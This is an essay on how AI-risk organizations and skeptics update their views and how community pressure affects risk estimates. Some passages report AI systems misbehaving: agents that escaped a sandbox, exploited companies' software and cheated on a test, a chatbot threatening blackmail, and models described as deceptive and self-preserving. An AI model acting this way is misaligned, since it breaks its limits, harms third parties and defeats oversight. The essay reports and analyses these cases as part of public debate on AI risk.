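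Marcus's fears about harm don't depend on any of this. In 2023, he thought the most powerful AI systems were unreliable, and he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training them. Unreliable systems can do harm by spreading falsehoods or giving dangerous advice. In September 2026, he wrote that AI was already doing harm and that the concentration of power in a few AI companies was itself very dangerous. He blames people who predict extinction for part of this, because he thinks their warnings make the technology sound so powerful that investors give the companies billions more. The warnings may have that effect, but they could still be true.

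In the same essay he says that machines are not yet superintelligent, though they presumably will be one day, and that he doesn't believe they will try to take over "at present nor anytime soon". His calm about extinction therefore now rests on what goals machines will have and how hard it would be to kill everyone, and no longer mainly on doubts about their ability. Rapid progress in mathematics doesn't refute either of those reasons, but it makes "anytime soon" somewhat harder to defend, and he could fairly be asked what he now means by it.

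### Kaplan and the agents that broke out

Jerry Kaplan, who has a 1979 doctorate in computer science and teaches a Stanford course on AI's social impact, was finishing an attack on the idea of superintelligence when the news about Hugging Face came out. He responded the next day in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. Kaplan rejects the assumptions that intelligence can be measured on one scale, that AI could improve itself without limit, and that it could develop goals of its own. The incident is relevant mainly to the last of these.

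According to Kaplan, OpenAI disabled the safeguards that would have prevented the attack and told the system to pursue advanced methods of breaking in. The system found flaws in both companies' software and used them to cheat on the test. After escaping, it did nothing for itself and only finished the task and reported its results. Kaplan takes this as proof that there is no independent will to worry about.

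Cal Newport, a computer scientist and fellow skeptic, reads the event in much the same way. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and thinks that people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do on the way. Both skeptics dismiss superintelligence but still take the danger seriously, and they see the incident as a reason to control companies more tightly.

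Readers of the essay challenged Kaplan's third point. One remarked that a calculator wired to a gun and programmed to fire when the answer is 13 needs no will of its own to shoot anyone who enters 6 + 7. Another argued that OpenAI's instructions and training had conflicted, and that what the system had learned to do wasn't what its users wanted. Kaplan appears to have replied in the discussion on Persuasion, agreeing that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for a language model to tell whether an instruction should apply in a given situation, but still blaming the leaky sandbox.

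That is a large concession. Pessimists such as Soares had been making this point since at least 2017 with the example of the broom in *Fantasia*, which does harm without hating anyone. Kaplan's essay is effective against the idea that machines will wake up and resent people, but much less effective against the idea that they will skillfully pursue a badly chosen goal.

The incident doesn't prove the pessimists right either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. An essay in Fortune (2026) notes that researchers had long expected trouble with autonomous agents, and that few people worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail and hack a professor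 in 2023, because it couldn't carry out the threat. Anyone who was calm for that reason should be less calm now. A journalist in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) had thought it premature to write about extinction, but began to take Soares's argument more seriously after seeing models do things they couldn't do six months earlier.

Kaplan was calm for a different reason, so he didn't have to react in the same way. In October, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called the fear of an AI uprising "complete and absolute nonsense", though he treated agents as a more serious matter than chatbots. There is no sign that he changed his argument between July and October.

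Kaplan's argument can't be tested as he set it up. He writes that AI systems can "by definition" only carry out the goals people give them, and that anything else they do is a bug. If an agent copied itself to another company's computers to avoid being shut down, or seized a power station, that would count as a bug too. A pessimist who says that a well-behaved model is only hiding its intentions makes an argument with the same flaw. Kaplan could make his view testable by saying what an agent would have to do, and under what instructions, before he would call its goal its own.

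## What happens to an organization when the risk it was founded on looks different?

Jerry Kaplan could give up his view of AI risk in a single essay, but Nate Soares would find it harder because he is the president of MIRI. He would have to persuade colleagues who took their jobs because they thought superintelligence would be deadly. He would also have to tell donors that the money they gave to warn the world should now go to something else, and they might reasonably ask why they should trust his judgment again. If MIRI's mission statement named the danger, he would have to rewrite that too.

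Leaders in this position can keep the organization's goal and change its program, adopt a new goal, shrink, or close. They can also reinterpret the evidence so that nothing has to change. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio, faced this choice after Jonas Salk developed a vaccine with its money and polio cases in the United States fell steeply. The foundation had a large network of volunteers who were good at raising money, and in 1958 it took up birth defects instead of closing. It is now called the March of Dimes.

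A trial with about 1.8 million children had shown that Salk's vaccine worked, so the foundation's leaders could hardly have claimed that polio was as dangerous as ever. No trial can show that superintelligence is safe before someone builds it, so the leaders of AI organizations can reinterpret the evidence much more easily.

### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI has changed course more often than its reputation suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He then concluded he had been "completely wrong" about this. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gives this history in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024).

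| Period | MIRI's main work |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning |
| From 2013 | Theoretical research on alignment |
| 2017–2020 | Alignment research with more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for better plans and writing up its views |
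| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

The change around 2003 reversed MIRI's founding belief. It was probably easy to make, since MIRI was only a few years old and its main thinker had changed his own mind. It also made MIRI's work seem more important, which a move toward optimism would not have done. MIRI's later appeal to donors omits the reversal and describes the organization's main focus "from 2000 to ~2022" as research on building AI without catastrophe (MIRI, 2025). Fundraising pages have to be short, but the omission is odd because the reversal is the best evidence that MIRI can abandon a founding belief.

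MIRI moved to advocacy in 2023, three years after Soares wrote that its 2017 research push had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI told supporters that its staff had grown "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem" in time. They had also become more hopeful, relatively speaking, that governments would agree to halt frontier AI. Politicians had taken the subject more seriously than MIRI expected. At one US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their p(doom).

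MIRI changed its program because the danger looked harder to avert, and the new program fit that more pessimistic view. This change is weak evidence of what MIRI would do if the danger looked smaller.

When an institute's research fails, its leaders can conclude that the problem is too hard for anyone or that their own approach was wrong. A reader who commented on MIRI's update on LessWrong leaned toward the second explanation. The reader wrote that perhaps 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches and that many of them shared similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that nobody could succeed within ten years. But MIRI's pessimism also depended on how little time it expected to have. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate put AGI nine years away, so a solution that took ten years could easily come too late.

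The update also counted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as bad news because they were more capable than some of the staff had expected. Matthew Barnett had argued in 2023 that GPT-4's grasp of human values was good news about the problem MIRI worked on. Both views could be right, but the update mentioned only the bad news.

Some people doubted that the organization could change direction with its leaders. A reader of MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that MIRI may have hired its staff largely for technical knowledge and "optimism about solving alignment". Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. In a footnote to the announcement, Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the choice. She thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed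 at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

MIRI also risked losing its donors. In December 2025 it began its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million, and admitted that it didn't know how many past funders would support the new work. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. Of those donors, 195 were new, and the 155 who had given before provided 62% of the money. MIRI doesn't report how many of its earlier donors gave nothing.

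Two gifts then mattered more than all of this. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, so about two-thirds of the money it then held came from people who gave after raising the alarm had become its purpose. These donors might well object if MIRI decided the alarm was unnecessary.

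Bourgon wrote that if a typical MIRI belief turns out to be wrong, the organization should "just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on". He describes its mission broadly, as making the long-term future go well, so MIRI could keep that mission even if it came to estimate the risk as much lower. However, he doesn't say what would show that the belief that AI is dangerous was wrong.

MIRI wants a halt to last until people understand AI far better and can keep powerful systems away from malicious or careless users. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe the draft treaty written by MIRI's governance team as a halt until development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. MIRI concedes that regulators may find it hard to tell when they have reached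 that point. Reaching it would show that the danger was over, but not whether it had ever been as great as MIRI thought.

### LawZero needs a danger and a remedy

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, depends on current AI being dangerous and on its own method offering a way out. LawZero (2025) announced its launch as a response to evidence that leading models were becoming deceptive, trying to preserve themselves and developing the wrong goals. Its remedy is Scientist AI, the system without goals of its own that Bengio credits for his new optimism. LawZero's website now promises "the strong safety guarantees which are urgently needed". If AI turned out to be fairly safe, few people would pay for such guarantees. If MIRI is right that no technical solution will arrive in time, the money would do more good in a campaign to halt AI development.

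Yet the two organizations share some supporters. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has backed LawZero partly through a fund run by Survival and Flourishing, and the related Survival and Flourishing Fund provided MIRI's matching money. A donor who isn't sure whether a technical solution exists can reasonably fund both approaches. That donor then has less reason than either organization's staff to defend one of them, but would still have been wrong about both if AI proved harmless.

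LawZero has grown quickly. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (The Logic) reports that it began in June 2025 with over 15 researchers and US$30 million, and had raised more than US$35 million by the time it announced a Gates Foundation grant. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, or US$216 million (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026), about six times the earlier total. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office, more researchers and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. An organization with offices on two continents and its own computing infrastructure can't shrink as easily as a small research group.

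The new funders also have reasons to give that have little to do with extinction. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that investing in Scientist AI strengthened the country's "sovereign AI capacity". If the risk looked much smaller in five years, LawZero's leaders could still justify it as a national research laboratory. That might make it easier for them to admit they had overestimated the danger, but it would also make them less likely to close the organization.

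At its launch, LawZero said its nonprofit structure would insulate it from "market and government pressures". Its website now mentions only market pressures, which is more accurate because two governments are among its main funders. The same page announces support from NVIDIA, whose chips many AI companies use.

Bengio told Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic think they must stay at the frontier to do anything good with AI, and that companies under such pressure come to see their own work as beneficial. He called this "motivated cognition" and said he had experienced it in his own research. The same could happen to LawZero's staff, whose work looks most beneficial if Scientist AI succeeds.

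In its launch statement and on its website, LawZero names no result that would make it abandon Scientist AI. Its board could ask it to name one. But the hard decisions Bengio described to Goldman were about whom to work with, how to share the research and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". They all assume that the method works. LawZero could promise to reconsider the method if, by a set date, its system is no better at spotting harmful actions than the monitors AI companies already use.

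### A campaign with one demand

PauseAI organizes protests and letter-writing campaigns in more than 15 countries for an international pause on advanced AI. In 2026, two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, told potential donors in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the pause is "an instrument, not our end goal", and that PauseAI would instead support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. This is a real condition for changing its program, but it concerns how best to respond to the danger and assumes that the danger exists.

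The same appeal lists five ways in which PauseAI's work could go wrong:

- people come to believe that the West would pause and China would win
- the public sees the movement as hostile to technology
- other causes capture it
- violent groups attach themselves to it
- it takes money or attention from more useful work

In the last of these cases, da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI could scale back, hand work to others or merge with similar groups. Few organizations tell donors so plainly when the organization itself should shrink. But the list of cases leaves out the possibility that AI is less dangerous than PauseAI believes.

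A campaign has a practical reason not to discuss changes in its view of the risk. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can't rally behind a hedged set of policies and needs "one clear, defensible demand". That is true of most campaigns, so a change in the leaders' estimate of the risk may never show up in their slogans.

An organization is sometimes right to keep its position when its estimate of the risk falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe, and that supporters would accept its drawbacks, such as delayed medical discoveries, if it removed at least one percentage point of risk. They should want a pause as long as they put the risk at 2% or more. If their estimate fell from 50% to 5%, they would be right to keep the same slogan, and critics who called them stubborn would be wrong. If it fell to 1%, they should stop calling for a pause.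 Da Rui and Fournes give no such threshold.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* asks for a pause until people know how to develop frontier AI safely and under democratic control, so a technical solution alone wouldn't end it. PauseAI (2024) proposes a ban on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would be permanent if the alignment problem proves unsolvable. Companies have since passed that limit many times without a global catastrophe, which is weak evidence that it was lower than it needed to be. PauseAI could reply that it wanted a wide margin of safety, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were well above the limit.

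PauseAI's structure makes it hard for members to change its message. National chapters run their own campaigns but may not contradict PauseAI's core documents, and the global team can revoke their right to use the name. Da Rui and Fournes want these rules to keep the movement from drifting into general hostility to AI. Their fear is reasonable, as a volunteer in Australia commented that about half the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. But the rules would equally constrain a chapter that came to think extinction was unlikely.

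PauseAI already uses fear of job loss to introduce people to the risk of extinction. If extinction came to look unlikely, the supporters who joined because of jobs would still be worried, and the movement could turn to employment, much as the polio foundation turned to birth defects. PauseAI's current leaders would presumably see that as a drift from its mission.

### When the danger has to be small, or manageable

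The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have depended on the opposite view. People read their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, for criticism of inflated claims about AI, and every impressive new model made the name harder to defend. In 2025 they renamed it after their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. The new name leaves room for AI that works very well. This is less of a change in position than it might seem, because in their 2024 book, also called *AI Snake Oil*, they had already accepted that the kind of AI behind ChatGPT was useful. They saved their harshest criticism for software that is supposed to predict how people will behave.

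Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would disprove the newer thesis. In an essay published with the *AI 2027* forecasters in November 2025, they agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future. The word "deployed" leaves them some room to keep the thesis, since a company might use such a system only in its own laboratories. Still, this is closer to a test of their central belief than anything in the appeals from MIRI, LawZero or PauseAI. Two authors with a newsletter can also commit to such a test more easily than an organization with a payroll. LeCun's AMI Labs has less freedom to do so, because its investors could lose a great deal if language models turned out not to be a dead end.

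AI companies need the danger to be manageable, since few investors would knowingly fund a product that would probably kill them. Anthropic presents itself as a company focused on safety, so it would also lose part of its appeal if the danger were trivial. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that if AI safety proved practically impossible, it would gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic thus named a condition for changing course, but it set no test for when that condition had been met.

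Later that year, Anthropic made a firmer promise to pause if its models became too powerful for its safety procedures. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would make little sense while competitors raced ahead. Da Rui and Fournes quote a more recent company statement that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Because this statement is about an option for the whole world, it commits Anthropic to much less than its earlier promise did.

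The belief that a careful company must stay at the frontier is also hard to disprove by studying the risk. If AI looks more dangerous, a careful company is more needed there, and if AI looks safer, the company has less reason to stop. The belief could still be right, but testing it would require evidence about the company's effect on its rivals, such as whether its products speed them up more than its example makes them careful.

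In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project valued safety, shared OpenAI's aims and came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Unlike the other organizations' conditions, this one includes a probability and a time limit. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival qualified, and the trigger is a rival's progress, not a change in OpenAI's estimate of the risk.

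### Is a fire service biased about fires?

An organization's mission explains why its staff pay attention to a risk, but it doesn't show that they have overestimated it. Nobody calls a fire service biased because it exists to put out fires. People are also often convinced of the risk before they join. Maxime Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years when he became convinced in 2023 that the race to superintelligence was the most urgent danger of the time. He then worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay, so a salary from the movement can't explain why he joined it. People who study a danger every day may know more about it than anyone else, and ignoring them because of their jobs would waste that knowledge.

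The public doesn't have to rely on a fire service to know how many fires there are, because insurers and statisticians count them too. American fire departments answered about 3 million fires in 1980 and 1.4 million in 2023. Everyone could see that the risk had fallen, and the departments responded by changing their program. Most of their calls are now for medical emergencies. Outsiders can count AI incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but they can't measure the risk of extinction that way. They have to judge AI risk organizations' arguments directly and compare the organizations' estimates with those of people whose jobs don't depend on the answer.

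An organization that closes hasn't necessarily concluded that the risk has fallen. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that helped establish the academic study of human extinction, closed in 2024 after years of administrative conflict with the university's philosophy faculty. PauseAI warned in mid-2026 that its money would run out in October and that it needed $300,000 a year to survive. PauseAI UK had funding only until the end of June.

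Groups short of money have a reason to sound certain. Da Rui and Fournes told potential donors that building their movement was "likely decisive to humanity's survival past the next few years". A group that described the danger as improbable but worth insuring against might have had more trouble raising money. If donors do prefer confident appeals, the organizations that survive will sound more certain than the average founder of such a group was, even if no founder changed their estimates.

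## What does it cost to disagree inside a community or company that shares a view of AI risk?

PauseAI can stop a national chapter from using its name if the chapter contradicts its core documents. Most people who work on AI risk have no such rule to follow, but many depend on people who share their view of the danger for a job, a grant or much of their social life. Someone who starts to disagree may lose some of this, or may keep quiet to avoid that risk. Lost friendships and missed invitations are harder to document than contracts and dismissals, because they usually become known only when the person affected, who is seldom neutral, writes about them.

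### Friends, homes and references

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticizing the main approach to studying existential risk from AI and other causes. They wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, some of which were about whether funders would turn against them. This is their own account, and because they didn't name the colleagues involved, those colleagues couldn't easily respond. Some readers suggested that colleagues had opposed the paper because they thought it was weak. Both explanations may be true, since people tend to judge an argument more harshly when they dislike its conclusion.

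The evidence about housing is weaker. Some people who work on AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area share houses with colleagues, so someone could plausibly lose their home after a falling-out over AI. This is inferred from their living arrangements rather than from documented cases of people having to move.

Fear of losing references, invitations and grants is easier to document than the losses themselves. In January 2023, a group of effective altruists anonymously published a long critique of their own movement because they were afraid for their careers. Their post is good evidence that they were afraid, but not that anyone would have retaliated. A researcher who isn't invited to a workshop rarely learns why, so even victims of retaliation might not be able to prove it.

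### Learning from colleagues or conforming to them

A skeptical forecaster in the same movement described milder pressure in 2023. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk from AI by dividing a catastrophe into six steps and multiplying their probabilities. Nate Soares objected that this method makes the risk look too small, because there are many routes to disaster. The forecaster wanted to give both views some weight, but felt that his social circle expected him to treat Carlsmith's method as refuted.

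If a group leads its members to dismiss a source, their p(doom) could change a lot. Suppose Carlsmith's method gives 5% and Soares's view gives 80%. A member who finds them equally credible should say 42.5%, but one who dismisses Carlsmith's method will say 80%. The group has then nearly doubled that member's estimate without asking anyone to state a particular number.

A defender of Soares's view thanked the forecaster for the post and agreed that "debunked" was too strong a word for what Soares had shown. But they disagreed about why people who move to the Bay Area often become more worried about AI. The forecaster saw this as a sign of social pressure. The defender replied that the opposite pressure is stronger in the rest of society, where the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and that the idea is easier to think through with people to discuss it with. Both explanations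 predict that newcomers will become more worried, so the observation can't show which is right. Following people who move away again would be more informative, because those who had only conformed should drift back toward their old estimates, unlike those who had learned good arguments.

Eli Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He later wrote that he had forgotten why, but thought it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Those people may well have known something he didn't. Without a note of what they told him, neither he nor anyone else can now tell how much of the change came from their arguments and how much from simply being around them.

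Pressure can also lower estimates. One respondent to a 2020 survey of AI risk researchers felt odd giving a 65% probability to outcomes that they expected many reputable peers to put at 10%. They gave the 65% anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. But they had noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities of AI transforming the world within ten years in two conversations with people likely to find high numbers off-putting.

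If many researchers softened their risk estimates in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements do. A 2021 survey by a MIRI employee did produce high estimates, but three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower ones for roughly similar questions. One person's report of softening their numbers is believable, but these surveys don't show that this is common.

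Listeners who suspect conformity may discount the risk estimates they hear. An employee of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, described finding the arguments for high risk persuasive but lowering the resulting estimate to about 5%, partly because of worries about the Bay Area's social environment. The employee noted that this kind of discounting gives worried researchers a reason to exaggerate. If everyone halved the numbers they heard, a researcher who believed 20% would have to say 40% to be understood correctly. Another reader agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it.

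### When the doubters leave

A group can become more uniform even if none of its members conform. Suppose an organization has 40 doubters with a p(doom) of 5% and 60 worried members with a p(doom) of 40%. Over a few years, 30 doubters and 10 worried members leave and nobody replaces them, so only 10 of the remaining 60 people are doubters.

| | At the start | After the departures |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters | 40 | 10 |
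| Worried staff | 60 | 50 |
| Average p(doom) | 26% | 34% |
| Chance that five people picked at random include no doubter | 7% | 39% |

The average rises by eight percentage points although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider comparing two staff surveys might conclude that evidence had made the staff more worried. The remaining doubters would also find it harder to speak up, because each would much more often be the only doubter in a meeting, and so more of them might leave.

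The 2021 survey shows how much estimates of AI risk can differ between organizations. It asked 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that an existential catastrophe would result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Respondents from MIRI averaged 80%, and those who named another employer averaged 28%. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, so its average is rough. The survey also can't show whether MIRI had hired people who were already pessimistic, persuaded people after they joined, or lost those who disagreed.

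Recruitment can have the same effect as departure. A former insider at the Center for Applied Rationality alleged that its workshops on clear thinking were secretly meant to make people afraid of AI and steer some of them toward projects like MIRI's. Someone who had attended two of the workshops replied that neither had seemed dishonest and that stories about the center conflicted.

Uniform groups may also stop finding the best objections to their own views. The skeptical forecaster complained that no community had put as much effort into arguments against AI risk as others had put into arguments for it. The defender of Soares's view answered that this mattered less in an old field, because people have already found most of the important arguments on both sides. That is a fair reply about arguments that only need to be found once, but the evidence about AI changes every few months, and a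 group without doubters may not notice when an old objection has become stronger.

### Communities that distrust the alarm

Critics of AI hype might be expected to treat a colleague who came to fear extinction in much the same way, but first-person accounts of this are harder to find. One well-known public rebuke doesn't show a group punishing one of its own, because its target, Geoffrey Hinton, had never belonged to this circle of critics. After Hinton left Google in 2023, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, called his warnings a "redemption tour". She objected that he hadn't supported Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. (Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her.) Whittaker was also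 attacking Hinton's past silence at least as much as his new opinion.

Critics who cooperated with the other side stayed prominent. Gary Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Gebru and her co-authors publicly criticized the letter for focusing on hypothetical dangers, but Marcus is still one of the best-known critics of AI hype. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote an essay with the *AI 2027* forecasters and went on publishing their newsletter. But none of the three had come to expect extinction, so their cases don't show what would happen to a critic who did. Rutger Bregman did change sides, but he is a historian with his own readers and doesn't depend on AI critics for work.

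Accounts may be scarce partly because people critical of AI hype are spread across universities, newsrooms and advocacy groups. Few of them share an employer, a funder or a house, so someone who changes their mind has less to lose and no common forum in which to announce it.

In ordinary university departments and in politics, it may long have been riskier to admit fear of AI than to express doubt about the danger. A participant in the discussion of the 2021 survey thought that someone who calls a strange new risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it probable sounds like a crackpot. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that for years people in politics mostly could not say that AI could cause extinction without risking their careers. These are two writers' observations, and neither writer counts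 the people whose careers suffered.

### A resignation at Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because he thought it was more likely to develop AI safely, according to *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026).

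Coxon gave up his equity by leaving Anthropic, according to Mills (2026), who interviewed him for *Scoop*. Axios reported that the company's stock market launch was only weeks away and could value it at $2 trillion. The blogger paddo (2026) adds in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon left before any of his shares had vested, so he lost expected pay rather than shares he already owned. He also said publicly that he was leaving the industry. This was a large sacrifice, but it meant he no longer needed a reference from anyone who worked there.

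Critics pointed out that he had been at Anthropic for only a short time (accounts vary from six weeks to four months) and hadn't worked on alignment. Others noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post, which suggested a planned campaign. In Fortune, Forlini (2026) complained that he didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. That was a little unfair, because in one post he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, though most readers could do nothing to bring one about.

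Several people who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also worked on safety there, backed Coxon's account. According to paddo, Dario Amodei told CNN five days after the resignation that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. It would have been awkward for Anthropic to punish Hubinger after that.

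Hubinger did face public criticism. Axios reports that many people saw his post as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing before the stock market launch. These accusations contradict each other, since the first assumes he harmed the company by accident and the second that he helped it on purpose. He had published much the same belief as other well-known researchers, but in language most of the public had never heard from someone in his job.

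Neither man disagreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk. Coxon disagreed about what to do, because he rejected the argument that a careful company should stay in the race in case a careless one wins it. Amodei's plan, published the day before the CNN interview, was to pace development without halting the training of models. Hubinger accepted the company's strategy but described the danger more bluntly than its official statements did. The episode shows that Anthropic's staff could express great alarm while employed there, but not how colleagues would react to an employee who said the risk was negligible and the safety teams were a waste of money.

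The replies to Coxon also show how a group can hide its opinions until one person speaks. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this in 1978. Suppose ten colleagues privately share a worry, and each will voice it only after a certain number of others have. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first person speaks, then the second, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second person needs to hear from two colleagues instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. An observer would then think only one of the ten was worried, although all of them are.

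paddo reports that Zvi Mowshowitz called the reaction to Coxon a preference cascade, which is what happens in the first group. Lichtenberg offers a less flattering possibility, an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible to people simply because they keep hearing it. Lichtenberg points out that this can happen to true claims as well as false ones. For the staff, Mowshowitz's explanation fits better. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked for help with pacing AI development in July, so many were worried before Coxon wrote anything.

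Public attention to dissenters varies widely. Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, whereas Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against data centers in the meantime. A future dissenter with the same message and willingness to give up shares therefore can't count on an audience like Coxon's.

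### Dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI used to include non-disparagement agreements in its exit papers, under which former employees who criticized the company could lose their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, and said the shares he expected to lose were worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Newsday reported that OpenAI released its former employees from the agreements after an outcry on social media. An open letter then asked other AI companies to stop using such terms. Four current OpenAI employees signed it anonymously, so some staff evidently still thought speaking out was risky.

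In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. When the news broke on October 1, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information". A week later the three published a four-page letter denying wrongdoing, and each gave a separate account online. The table is based on Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

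| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Their account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and didn't act on her request to remove it. |
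| Mikita Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and cross-company work on keeping AI models possible to monitor | He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. |

OpenAI rejected this explanation. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't publish the details. The three also denied leaking concerns to The Information, which had reported in September on the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's newest model.

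The public evidence consists of accounts from the three people OpenAI dismissed and the company's general denial. Even proof that they had broken a rule wouldn't settle why they were dismissed, because a company can enforce a rule more strictly against critics than against everyone else. To find out, an outsider would have to compare their treatment with that of employees who had mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI holds those records and may have legitimate reasons to keep them private.

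The dismissals could discourage dissent whatever the motive. Employees who don't know exactly what conduct led to a dismissal may avoid anything like it, including the frank conversations with outside auditors that the company says it wants. The three dismissed employees wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. They are parties to the dispute, and only a confidential survey of the remaining staff could show how many now speak less freely.

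The two sides hardly disagreed on the substance. OpenAI accepted the letter's point that companies must ensure advanced models can still be monitored, said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, and praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". As at Anthropic, nobody had lost their job because their p(doom) was unusual.

### Critics who did well

Some groups reward people who argue against them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety work, awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Quintin Pope. Soares had warned that AI's abilities would suddenly leap ahead of its alignment, and Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect this. The other went to three economics writers who argued that financial markets didn't expect transformative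 AI soon. They reasoned that interest rates would rise if investors expected either enormous growth or extinction, because investors would see less point in saving. Another prize went to an essay that put the chance of AI systems deceiving their trainers by default at under 1%.

People in these communities also read criticism. Cremer and Kemp's post received many upvotes from the community they criticized, and Matthew Barnett's challenge to MIRI drew long replies from people he criticized. This is evidence against the idea that communities worried about AI silence everyone who disagrees. But a prize for a good essay doesn't help someone with doubts who doesn't write well, and people who enjoy reading a critic may still hesitate to hire one. The widely read critics are also the ones who decided that speaking up was worth the consequences.

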